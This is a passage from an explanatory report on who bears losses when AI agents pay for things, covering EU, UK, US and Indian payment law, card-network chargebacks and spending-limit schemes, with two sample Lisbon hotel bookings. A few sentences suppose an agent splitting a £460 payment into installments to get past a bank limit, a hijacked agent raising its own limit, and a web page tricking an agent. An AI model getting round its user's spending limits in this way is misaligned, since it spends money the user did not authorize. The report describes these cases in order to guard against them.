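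- **Small amounts.** Online payments of up to 30 euros are exempt until the payer has spent 100 euros or made five payments since the last authentication. An agent could buy a museum ticket this way, but neither sample booking.
- **Low fraud risk.** A payment of up to 500 euros can be exempt if very little of the money in the bank's comparable payments is lost to fraud. For online card payments, the maximum is 1 euro in 10,000. Both sample bookings are under 500 euros.

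The low-risk exemption also requires the bank to check for unusual behavior. Freshfields notes that legitimate activity by AI agents can, within seconds, produce patterns that fraud systems would flag as suspicious. The firm suggests that banks could consider the user's original instruction and the agent's identity. Companies have a further exemption for dedicated payment systems closed to consumers, if regulators are satisfied that these are secure enough.

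Under Article 74, if the payer's bank did not require strong customer authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. This holds even if the payer was grossly negligent. A bank that lets an AI agent pay under an exemption from this authentication therefore has good reason to make sure first that its terms cover what the agent does.

### Refunds when the amount was left open

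PSD2 also gives payers a right to a refund of some payments that they *did* authorize. Under Article 76, it applies when the merchant started the payment or the payer started it through the merchant, as with a card. Two conditions must hold:

- the payer's authorization did not state the exact amount
- the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected, given earlier spending, the contract with the bank and the circumstances

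The rule works well for charges that hotels and car rental companies sometimes add to a customer's card after the stay or rental. It also suits AI agents, because a user who gives standing permission does not know the exact amount in advance. In the over-budget booking, the user could cite the 400 limit and request a refund of the whole 460, not only the extra 60. The bank can require the user to prove both conditions, so a saved copy of the instruction would be useful.

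The bank's best argument would be that the agent had the exact price when it confirmed the payment. If a court treats the agent's act as the user's own, the authorization did state the amount, and the user loses the right. The user has a stronger case if they gave a booking site an open mandate and let the site set the price. The right does not help with the non-refundable booking, because 380 is less than the user expected to pay.

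Article 77 gives the payer eight weeks from the debit to request the refund, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. If the bank debits the money on March 1 for a stay in June, the user must notice the problem and request the refund by April 26, well before the trip.

Consumers who pay by direct debit in euros have a stronger right to a refund, which they can claim within the same eight weeks without giving any reason. This would cover both sample bookings. Few hotels accept direct debits, perhaps partly because of this right. The user would still owe the hotel under the contract, so a refund of 380 for the non-refundable room might only mean that the user has to argue with the hotel instead of the bank.

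### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU is close to replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved it on May 5, 2026, by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to the Council voting results that Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

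The regulation was still not law in early December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the committee approved the text again on December 1 and that Parliament scheduled its final vote for December 14. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and that most of it applies 21 months after that. If the EU publishes it in early 2027, PSD2's rules on consent will continue to apply until about the end of 2028.

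The final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the basic idea of consent and the 50-euro share. The most useful change for users of AI agents is that banks will have to let customers set a spending limit for each payment method, either per payment or over a period such as a day or week. Under PSD2, customers can set such limits only if their bank chooses to offer them. According to The Portugal Brief, Article 51 prohibits banks from changing these limits on their own.

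A customer who raises a limit through an app or by phone will need strong customer authentication and then, by default, have to wait four hours. The customer can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change only takes effect after the existing delay. Lawmakers wanted to protect people whom a fraudster has talked into raising a limit. The delay would also stop a hijacked agent from raising its own limit and emptying the account before the user notices. But a user who decides at midnight to book the room at 460 may have to wait until morning or use another card.

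The text also makes it harder for banks to prove that a payer authorized a payment, because a record of strong customer authentication will not necessarily be enough. *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026) adds that an issuer will have to refund the payment if it cannot show the customer that its fraud monitoring ran. These rules would help a user whose agent completed the authentication without permission.

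A bank with objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence will be able to delay a refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. It must then either pay or give its reasons and evidence for refusing. Before it concludes that the customer was grossly negligent, it must invite the customer to explain what happened. An agent's log of the instruction and its own actions, which the agent provider usually holds, could be important evidence at this stage.

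Lawmakers also recognized that a payer can be deceived into consenting to a payment. They considered it too expensive to refund every such payment, so they limited the new right to a full refund to consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank. This right does not cover a user whose AI agent books the wrong room because a web page tricked it. The user would have to argue instead that the payment was unauthorized.

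The regulation may cover some agent providers. It excludes companies that supply only technical services and never hold the customer's money, but it does not count *payment initiation*, which means starting a transfer from a customer's account at another bank, as a technical service. A provider whose agent starts such transfers may therefore need a license. Its users could still claim refunds from their own bank, and the bank could then recover the money from the provider if the fault lay in the provider's part of the payment. Pinsent Masons thinks a new regulated category for agent payments could emerge.

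### Britain

The EU's new regulation will not apply in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates payment companies. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* contains a separate rule on dynamic linking. The rule has the same requirements for the amount and payee, so British banks face the same difficulty with agents that buy later. These banks offer variable recurring payments, in which a customer sets limits in advance for a series of bank transfers.

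*UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that the FCA plans a framework for AI agents in finance. The framework would cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions. A rule on delegated authority could settle whether a limit the user gives only to the agent also binds the bank.

### The result for the two bookings

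Under PSD2, the result depends mainly on what the user agreed with the bank and whether the user confirmed the payment.

| How the agent paid | Over-budget booking, 460 | Non-refundable booking, 380 |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirmed the amount and payee in the bank's app | Authorized, so no refund | Authorized, so no refund |
| The bank's terms let the agent pay hotels up to 400 alone | The bank should decline it, and probably owes a refund of 460 if it does not | Probably authorized, so no refund |
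| The bank's terms do not provide for agents, and the bank required no authentication | The user has a good argument for a refund of 460 | The user has a weaker argument for a refund of 380 |

If the bank's terms do not mention agents, the user can argue in both cases that nobody consented in the agreed form. The argument is weaker for the non-refundable booking, which cost no more than the user was willing to pay. Banks can remove the argument by blocking agents or covering them in their terms.

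A user who gets a refund for the over-budget booking should also cancel the room before the deadline, because the contract with the hotel still stands.

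## Undoing a purchase: chargebacks and withdrawal rights

Rules on unauthorized payments give little help to a user whose own agent made a bad booking. Card networks also let customers dispute some payments they did authorize, for example when a hotel has no room for them on arrival. A successful dispute leads to a *chargeback*, which reverses the payment but leaves the contract in place. European consumers can sometimes cancel the contract itself by using a right to withdraw.

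### From complaint to arbitration

Chargebacks depend mainly on the card networks' private rules. Visa publishes its rulebook, except for competitive information and some security details, and Mastercard publishes a guide to chargebacks. These rules bind banks, so a cardholder has to persuade the issuing bank to start a chargeback.

Suppose a guest has paid in advance by Visa card and arrives in Lisbon to find the hotel full. The dispute proceeds as follows:

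1. The guest asks the hotel for a refund. For most complaints about goods and services, the issuer cannot go further until the guest has tried this.
2. If the hotel refuses, the guest complains to the issuer, which picks one of Visa's permitted grounds and files the dispute. The money goes back to the issuer from the hotel's bank, which normally takes it from the hotel.
3. The hotel accepts the loss or sends evidence through its bank, generally within 30 days.
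4. If the evidence does not convince the issuer, it opens *pre-arbitration*, a last attempt by the two banks to settle.
5. If they still disagree, Visa decides the case. The losing bank pays fees that can run to several hundred dollars.

In fraud disputes, the hotel's bank must open pre-arbitration to contest the claim. Mastercard's procedure is similar but generally gives the merchant's bank 45 days to respond. According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, merchants often have less time than the rulebooks allow because their banks and payment processors set earlier deadlines.

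Arbitration makes little sense for either sample booking, since the fees could exceed the price of the room. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, or roughly four for every 10,000 transactions.

American credit card users also have a statutory right to dispute a charge for services they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Under Regulation Z, the cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

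### The grounds for a dispute

Four chargeback grounds matter most for a hotel booking. The card networks also have others, such as a charge that differs from the amount on the receipt.

| Ground | What the cardholder claims | Evidence the hotel might send |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone else paid without permission | Proof that the cardholder took part in the purchase |
| Service not received | The hotel had no room | A record that the guest checked in, or that the room stood ready |
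| Not as described | The room differed from the hotel's description | The listing and photographs |
| Cancelled service | The guest cancelled and did not get the refund that was due | The cancellation policy, and proof that the customer accepted it |

The cardholder usually has 120 days to dispute a payment. For fraud, the period runs from the payment date. For a service that never arrived, it runs from the date the cardholder expected the service, but ends no later than 540 days after the payment. If the user pays on March 1 for a stay that begins on June 10, the deadline for a claim to reach the network is June 29 for fraud and October 8 for a room that was never provided.

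The over-budget booking fits none of the four grounds. The user let the agent use the card, the hotel has a room ready, and both the listing and the charge show a price of 460. But if the user cancels in time and the hotel keeps the money, the ground for cancelled services applies. The right to cancel comes from the contract, and the chargeback helps the user enforce it.

The user has no such right with the non-refundable booking. Under Visa's rules, the outcome depends on whether the hotel properly disclosed its cancellation policy at the time of purchase. An online merchant can often show this by proving that the customer had to click to accept the policy, and here the agent clicked for the user. The user has a good case if the hotel's page labeled the room refundable or hid the policy, but then the hotel made the mistake, not the agent.

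Even a claim that the room was "not as described" compares it with what the merchant offered, not with what the user wanted. Wagman calls this gap "authorized, delivered, and wrong". TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* repeats an example from lawyers at Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, but only the agent did anything wrong.

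TinyFish expects dissatisfied users to choose the closest available ground for a chargeback, such as goods "not as agreed". Some may also claim fraud. A false fraud claim could succeed if the hotel doesn't respond, and the hotel would then lose money despite having sold exactly what the agent ordered. A hotel that responds can point out that the booking is in the cardholder's own name.

The issuer may also need more information about the purchase than it has. According to Forte's *Visa updates and clarifications to dispute rules language*, Visa decided to require issuers to describe the purchase in detail when they file a dispute over cancelled goods or services. If an agent made the purchase, the user may have to get those details from the agent's log.

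### How authentication shifts fraud losses

When a thief uses a card online, the merchant normally bears the loss. A merchant can avoid this by using 3-D Secure (Visa's version is Visa Secure), a standard that lets the issuer check the cardholder's identity during checkout. If the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity but the purchase turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer generally can't charge it back as fraud and bears the loss. The merchant can still face chargebacks for other reasons, such as a complaint about a hotel room.

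The check works poorly with agents. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the issuer's software can compare up to 150 pieces of data, such as the buyer's device, location and typing rhythm. An agent connects from a data center and doesn't type, so the software tends to flag the purchase and require a code or fingerprint. The agent can't supply either, so the purchase fails if the user is asleep.

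Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, a merchant can also defeat a fraud claim by producing two older, undisputed purchases on the same card that match the new one in details such as the device or internet address. Visa says that since October 2025, American purchases that go through Visa Secure can qualify for this protection automatically. But a purchase made by an agent in a data center may not match any of the user's earlier ones, so a merchant that accepts agents could lose this defense.

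PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. Blocking a payment leaves no charge to dispute, but it also stops purchases that customers want.

### What Visa and Mastercard have changed

The networks prefer agents to identify themselves and pay with a payment token, a substitute card number that can be restricted to one merchant or amount. In late 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent sends the merchant three signed pieces of data showing that Visa has approved the agent, which customer it is shopping for, and which payment details it is using. FBT Gibbons reports that the system rejects purchases outside the user's limits before the issuer authorizes them. That would stop the over-budget booking, but it would stop the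 non-refundable one only if the limits included the cancellation terms.

Since April 2026, Visa's rules have expressly covered purchases by agents, requiring identity checks and tokens. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* lists further requirements, including that the cardholder define the payment instructions and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. It also quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

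This clause rules out most fraud claims against a user's own agent. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports Visa's confirmation that its zero-liability guarantee applies to purchases by AI agents. The guarantee is compatible with the clause if it protects users only against agents they never authorized, such as one that a thief runs with a stolen card. In that case, it would not help with the sample bookings.

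The retention period seems too short for travel. If the agent pays on March 1, the confirmation may disappear after June 29, but the user has until October to dispute the charge if the room isn't provided. Users should keep their own copy. Even a saved confirmation shows only what the agent ordered. TinyFish notes that the dispute process doesn't collect the user's original request, how the agent interpreted it, or why it chose that room.

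In July 2026, Visa announced that agents had made live purchases through its program, involving more than 30 European issuers and four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. According to Visa, the users authenticated all these purchases with *passkeys*, digital keys that a person typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. A passkey can show that the user gave an instruction, but not that the agent followed it.

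Mastercard has relied more on products than on rules. It offers tokens for agents and a program called Agent Pay, but FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Neither Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide nor Visa's public guides include a chargeback ground specific to agents. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* concludes that the division of losses among merchants, issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud. Visa's clause, however, nearly settles the question against a user who just wants a refund from the bank.

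Visa's framework also fits poorly with consumer law. It treats the company that runs the paying agent as an intermediary, while most consumer rules assume that the merchant deals directly with the customer, as three lawyers argue in an article summarized in Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026). A hotel that shows its cancellation policy to the agent may satisfy the card network even if the guest never sees the policy.

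### American Express and agent errors

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover erroneous purchases made by AI agents. It can promise this without negotiating with thousands of banks because it is both the network and the issuer for many of its cards.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms on which the company covers purchases that an agent gets wrong. The terms apply to American credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software tools for agents. It must also send the company the user's *authenticated purchase intent*, a record of what the user asked for and confirmed. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the user must first try to return it to the merchant, if possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from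 the error.

Suppose the intent record for the Lisbon trip contains both "at most 400 in total" and "refundable". The non-refundable booking then deviates from the record, and the user could claim 380 after the hotel refuses to take the room back. For the over-budget booking, the user would first have to cancel the room, which normally results in a full refund of 460. A user who prefers to keep the room probably can't claim the extra 60, because the terms require the user to attempt a return.

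The American Express terms exclude claims in which the user's intent is subjective or impossible to verify, giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. If a user asks for a really nice room and the agent books a gloomy one, the terms therefore don't cover the mistake. This exclusion is sensible, since American Express would otherwise have to cover purchases that merely disappointed the user, but it leaves out many tasks for which people want an agent's judgment.

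It is doubtful whether anyone can use the protection yet. In the same terms, American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future" and provide a list of registered agents and full conditions later. Kiplinger described it as available in November. In December, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported only that each card's usual benefits and protections would apply. Users should get written confirmation that the protection applies before relying on it to let an agent book non-refundable rooms.

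The company also tries to prevent errors with a system that checks an agent's purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before payment (Begeek, *Achats par IA*, 2026). Catching errors this way lowers the cost of the guarantee. That cost is probably small for now because few people shop through agents, as Kubinec (2026) noted in Fortune when the company announced the plan.

### Assigning the loss in advance

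American Express voluntarily offers to absorb these losses, while Wagman proposes a general rule that would put each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

Wagman's precedent is the introduction of chip cards. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit, and the issuer generally bore the loss when someone used it in a shop. Chips are much harder to copy, but they help only if the card has one and the shop's terminal reads it. In October 2015, the card networks changed their rules for most shops in the United States. The merchant's side now bore the loss if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply at those that did.

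A similar rule for agents might put the loss on an agent provider that skipped a price check, or on a hotel that ignored a signed request for a refundable room. Wagman adds that once a rule assigns a risk to someone, insurers can price it.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anyone can check whether a terminal reads chips, and the answer does not depend on what a customer meant. Only limits that the user entered in a definite form are nearly as clear-cut. With vaguer requests, a panel deciding thousands of small disputes could not study each conversation at reasonable cost.

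The networks also had contracts with the banks on both sides of every card payment, so they could impose the new rule on everyone it needed to bind. An agent provider may have no contract with Visa. Agent registration may change this, since a network could refuse tokens to any provider that does not accept liability for breaking a user's limits.

Without such a condition, who pays may depend on bargaining power. TinyFish expects large merchants to use contracts to shift the risk to agent platforms, which small merchants usually can't do. A family-run hotel in Lisbon might bear losses that a chain would avoid, even though neither could have prevented them.

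Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will settle who is liable, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss. The chip-card rule fits this argument poorly, since it was itself a private rule. The networks that wrote it were mostly moving losses between banks and merchants, and would not have to bear those losses themselves. They are in much the same position with agents, so they may be better placed to write a liability rule than Wagman suggests.

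In the meantime, users can try to recover their money from the agent provider. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and their banks largely settled, usually against the user, and sees the greater legal risk in disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf.

### Withdrawing from the contract

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys something online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, so a user does not have to prove that the agent made an error. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. If the trader fails to inform the consumer of the right, the period can last up to 12 months longer. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the consumer often has to pay to send goods back.

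The right of withdrawal suits purchases by AI agents well because it doesn't depend on why the user is unhappy. If an agent buys red shoes that its user dislikes, the user can return them whether the agent misread the request, the request was vague or the user changed their mind. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal button on it, which an agent could press on its user's instructions.

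The right does not cover either hotel booking. Article 16 of the directive excludes accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services if the contract sets a specific date or period. The exception exists because the trader has reserved capacity that may be hard to resell at short notice, but it applies even if the consumer cancels so early that the hotel could still resell the room. The user can still cancel the over-budget booking under the hotel's own terms, but the non-refundable booking stands.

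In Europe, Visa also lets a card issuer dispute a payment if the consumer withdrew within the 14-day period and the merchant kept the money. The consumer can then enforce the withdrawal through the bank instead of a court. The right to withdraw doesn't cover a room booked for fixed dates, so the consumer can't undo the non-refundable booking this way either.

If the agent books the hotel and flight together as a package holiday, EU law lets the traveler cancel at any time before departure for a reasonable fee. This is weaker than a true right to withdraw, because the fee may be high shortly before the trip.

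US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from online purchases. The federal three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at a buyer's home and certain temporary locations, but not purchases made entirely online. California has a narrower rule for lodging in the state, which lets guests who book at least 72 hours before check-in cancel without penalty within 24 hours of the confirmation.

A rule like California's would let the user cancel both sample bookings for free if they noticed the mistake when reading the confirmation the next morning. It costs hotels little, since a room cancelled within a day of booking is usually easy to resell. A designer could copy the rule without new legislation by letting the agent book without approval only where free cancellation lasts at least a day, and by having it send the user the price and cancellation terms immediately.

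### How long a payer has

If the user can't cancel the contract, the choice of payment method determines how long there is to get the money back.

| Payment method | Time to reverse the payment | What the payer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard | Usually 120 days; for a missing service, counted from the expected date and at most 540 days after payment | One of the network's grounds |
| US bank debit from a consumer's account | About 60 days | A signed statement that the payer did not authorize the debit, or that it broke the terms of the authorization |
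| European direct debit in euros | 8 weeks, or 13 months if unauthorized | No reason within the 8 weeks |
| Instant transfer | None once the money has arrived | The recipient's agreement to return it |

In an American bank debit, a merchant collects money from the customer's checking account. If the user's authorization lets a hotel collect at most $400 and the hotel takes $460, the user can ask the bank to return the debit. A limit the user gave only to the agent doesn't count, because the bank looks at the authorization the merchant received.

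An instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can usually refuse if the payer authorized the transfer. The bank may still have to refund an unauthorized transfer, even if it never recovers the money. For some payments in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to an ordinary one, the payer has no claim to a refund even if the payment was unauthorized.

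A shorter period for reversing a payment can be more useful than a longer one. A cardholder has months to dispute the non-refundable booking but no grounds for doing so, whereas someone who paid by European direct debit can claim a refund for eight weeks without giving a reason. An agent allowed to choose the payment method therefore also chooses how much protection its user has. A designer could let it pay by card or direct debit without approval but require approval for an instant transfer of the same amount.

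## Bank payment permissions with built-in limits in Britain and India

Chargebacks and withdrawal rights help only after the money has gone. A bank that knows its customer's limits can instead refuse a payment that breaks them. Banks in Britain and India already do this under standing permissions, no matter who asks for the money.

### Variable recurring payments in Britain

A *variable recurring payment* (VRP) is one of a series of bank transfers that a licensed payment company starts from a customer's account under a single lasting consent. The amounts can differ. Under Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), part of the British technical standard, the customer confirms the consent with the bank using strong customer authentication, and later payments need no confirmation. An AI agent working through such a company could therefore make payments when its user is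 not present.

Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* calls the limits that the customer agrees to "control parameters". For the Lisbon trip, priced here in pounds, a consent might look like this:

| Field | Value for the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| Payee | One booking site's bank account |
| Maximum per payment | £400 |
| Maximum per period | £400 per calendar month |
| Start and expiry | March 1 to March 31 |

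The payment company sends these values to the bank, which shows them to the customer for approval and then stores them. When the agent wants to pay for a room, the bank checks the request in roughly this way:

1. The payment company sends the bank the amount, the payee and a reference to the consent.
2. The bank checks that the consent is still in force and that the payee matches.
3. It compares the amount with the maximum per payment.
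4. It adds the amount to what it has already paid under the consent that month and compares the total with the monthly maximum.
5. It pays if the request passes every check and the account holds enough money. Otherwise it refuses.

The user can withdraw the consent through the payment company or directly at the bank. Withdrawing it at the bank is valuable with AI agents because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Withdrawal prevents only later payments, and the card networks' chargeback rules don't apply to earlier ones because the money moves by bank transfer.

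Each consent covers a single payee, according to Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*. This limit suits paying an electricity bill better than booking a hotel through an agent that compares options across the web. The user would have to choose a booking site first, and the agent could then choose only among that site's rooms.

Britain also has a version for payments that a person should see. Under Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026), the customer authenticates each payment with dynamic linking, so the limits in the consent can be looser. An agent provider could use the first version for cheap purchases and the second for expensive ones, which would be a form of staged authority.

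### Current use and the commercial scheme

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required the industry to develop a VRP standard in 2020, according to OBIE, the body that wrote it. Customers have mainly used VRPs for *sweeping*, moving money between their own accounts, for example into savings. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Open banking update* (2025), VRPs made up 16% of payments through open banking, the system that lets other companies connect to people's bank accounts.

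The scheme for paying businesses is much newer. In 2025, 31 firms set up the UK Payments Initiative to run it. British regulators had expected the first live payments in early 2026, but the scheme launched on June 2, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026). Modulr, a payment company, says the first wave covers energy and utilities, telecoms, financial services, government and charities.

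Hotels and booking sites are not on that list. Modulr expected the scheme to admit more businesses in the second half of 2026, but Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK's cVRP moment* (2026) warned in May that the scheme would take longer to reach online shopping than many had hoped. The regulators planned to evaluate how widely businesses had adopted these payments by the end of the year, according to the FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025). The standard therefore makes the Lisbon consent possible, but a traveler may not be able to set it up today.

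### Splitting a purchase into small payments

If the bank refuses a £460 payment under this consent for the over-budget booking, an agent built to finish its task might try to pay in parts, or the site might offer installments.

| Payment in March | Within £400 per payment? | Total for March if the bank pays | The bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| £115 | Yes | £115 | Pays |
| £115 | Yes | £230 | Pays |
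| £115 | Yes | £345 | Pays |
| £115 | Yes | £460 | Refuses |

If the consent limited only single payments, all four payments would go through. The monthly limit stops the last one, but the site already has £345, and if the agent has accepted the booking, the user still owes the site £115. A designer can avoid this by having the agent provider's software compare the full price with the remaining monthly allowance before the agent accepts anything.

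A monthly limit also resets each month. If the consent were still running on April 1, the bank would pay the last £115. Spark's *Variable Recurring Payment* gives a sample one-year consent with limits of £250 per payment and £500 per calendar month. The payee could collect about £6,000 within these limits. For a single purchase, such as a hotel stay, an early expiry date is as important as the monthly limit.

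### UPI Circle in India

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), moves money instantly between bank accounts. The account holder normally confirms each payment with a PIN. In August 2024, NPCI introduced UPI Circle, which lets an account holder share the use of an account with people who otherwise depend on cash. The circular that created it, reproduced by TaxGuru (2024), provides for two kinds of delegation.

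Under *partial delegation*, the second person proposes each payment and the account holder completes it by entering the PIN. According to the payment app PhonePe, the payment fails if the account holder ignores or declines the request. The usual UPI limits apply because the account holder decides on every payment.

Under *full delegation*, the second person can make payments alone, up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 per month (about $53 and $158). The account holder can set a lower monthly limit. For the first 24 hours after the two people link up, both kinds of delegation are capped at ₹5,000 a day, which limits losses if a fraudster has talked someone into linking. An account holder can delegate to at most five people.

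As in Britain, the monthly cap stops splitting, because after three payments of ₹5,000 the second person can't make a fourth until the next month. But on BHIM, a UPI app, the account holder can set a delegation to last from one month to five years, according to Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors, young users* (2025). Over five years, payments within the monthly cap could total ₹900,000.

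In October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software, including AI software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the conditions. The account holder must approve the link with two-factor authentication, and the software can pay only merchants in India. The caps stay at ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 per month, and the bank must check the identity of the device and the user before each debit. Unlike a British VRP consent, this permission does not name a payee, so an agent could compare Indian shops and pay whichever it chose.

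The monthly cap applies separately to each device or program, and a user can link up to five, so five linked agents could together spend ₹75,000 a month. A user who wants to limit total spending has to divide the budget among the agents or link only one.

It is unclear which agents qualify, because NPCI must first approve each type of software and, as Khaitan & Co noted in November 2025, NPCI had not yet published a list. Dubey's *UPI on Internet of Things* says that a permission ends automatically after six months without use. Dubey expects disputes over whether an agent exceeded its delegated authority or whether a payment reflected what the user wanted. The caps limit the money at stake in each dispute but don't resolve it.

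### Advance notice of recurring payments

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has separate rules for subscriptions and other recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI. Its *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since April 21, requires the customer to authenticate the permission and the first payment. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 each need no further authentication. The threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.

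At least 24 hours before each payment, the issuer must notify the customer of the merchant, the amount, the time and the reason for the debit. The customer can then opt out of that payment or the whole permission.

This notice contains much of what an approval screen would, but the payment goes through if the customer doesn't respond, which it wouldn't under partial delegation. The notice is more convenient for an expected electricity bill, while partial delegation is safer for a purchase that an agent chose by itself. A day's notice is also too slow for an agent booking a room for tonight.

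The rules on recurring payments do not cap the monthly total. The customer can set a maximum for each payment if the amount varies, but the customer's other limits do not apply to these payments. The customer's main protection against repeated charges is therefore to read the notices.

In November 2026, the Reserve Bank proposed requiring banks to let customers set per-payment, per-payee and daily limits on other digital payments, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). Banks would also have to offer a "stop switch" that blocks outgoing payments. The switch would not stop existing recurring permissions, so a user who pressed it because an AI agent was misbehaving would have to cancel those separately. The draft is open for comment until December 14.

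### What the limits cannot express

Neither the British consent nor the Indian permissions have a field for cancellation terms, so the bank cannot recognize the non-refundable booking.

The table assumes that the booking site accepts the payment method and that the agent can use partial delegation on the same terms as a person. In the Indian rows, the site is Indian and prices are in dollars.

| Permission | Over-budget booking, 460 | Non-refundable booking, 380 |
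|---|---|---|
| British VRP with a limit of 400 | The bank refuses | The bank pays |
| UPI Circle, partial delegation | The user sees the price and can decline | The user sees an acceptable price but perhaps not the terms |
| UPI Circle, full delegation | Refused, because it exceeds ₹5,000 | Refused, because it exceeds ₹5,000 |

Full delegation blocks the non-refundable booking only because the Lisbon hotel costs far more than the cap. If a user set a monthly limit of ₹4,000 and asked for a refundable guesthouse in Jaipur, the limit would still allow a ₹3,800 room that was non-refundable or booked for the wrong dates.

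In Britain, the payee field can partly solve this problem. If a booking site sold only refundable rooms, a consent limited to that site would prevent the agent from paying for a non-refundable one. But few such sites exist, and a user who relied on one could not book most of the rooms on the market. Otherwise, the refund condition has to be stored in a separate record, such as the signed mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol.

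### Pilots with AI agents in India

The Indian payment company Razorpay has announced two pilots with NPCI. In October 2025, it described one with OpenAI, in which ChatGPT users buy groceries from the online shop BigBasket (Razorpay, 2025). The agent searches the catalog, shows the user some products and places the order after a single confirmation. The design draws on UPI Circle and another UPI feature, Reserve Pay.

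With Reserve Pay, a customer sets aside money for several later payments and does not have to enter a PIN for each one. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI* gives the limit as ₹10,000 for 90 days. The reserve protects better against splitting than a monthly cap does, because it does not renew itself and the customer has to approve a new one once the agent has spent it.

The second pilot, which Razorpay (2026) announced in February, let a small group of users order food and groceries through Anthropic's Claude from the delivery companies Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto. The user approves one spending limit per merchant through Reserve Pay. In one example, someone asks for tea and samosas for a team, and Claude presents the options and orders after one confirmation. In another, someone asks for dinner for two under ₹1,000, and Claude picks the restaurant, fills the cart and places the order. It is unclear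 whether the second user sees the final order before Claude places it, so the example could involve approval of that order or only standing permission.

Neither announcement gives figures on completed orders, mistakes or refunds, so the pilots show how an agent can connect to UPI but not how often it buys the right thing. Razorpay's chief executive, Harshil Mathur, called the payments "transparent, reversible, secure". "Reversible" is too strong if he meant that users can revoke consent, because revoking consent stops later payments but does not refund a mistaken order.

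NPCI then planned a national standard, the Unified Agentic Protocol, to register and verify AI agents and set limits on their authority. It would let agents make small payments without approval for each one, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, adds that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and that NPCI planned rules on liability. Agents would probably buy groceries first, and might later respond to sales or buy investments at a set price.

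NPCI postponed the launch the night before it was due in September 2026, because it still needed the Reserve Bank's clearance. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that work on user protection, governance standards and liability when agents go wrong would take a few more months. UPI already had spending caps, so the delay suggests that low limits alone did not settle who should pay when an agent stays within them but buys the wrong thing.

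## Approval of every purchase: ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase, however small. This is stricter than the British and Indian permissions, which let software make payments within limits without approval for each one.

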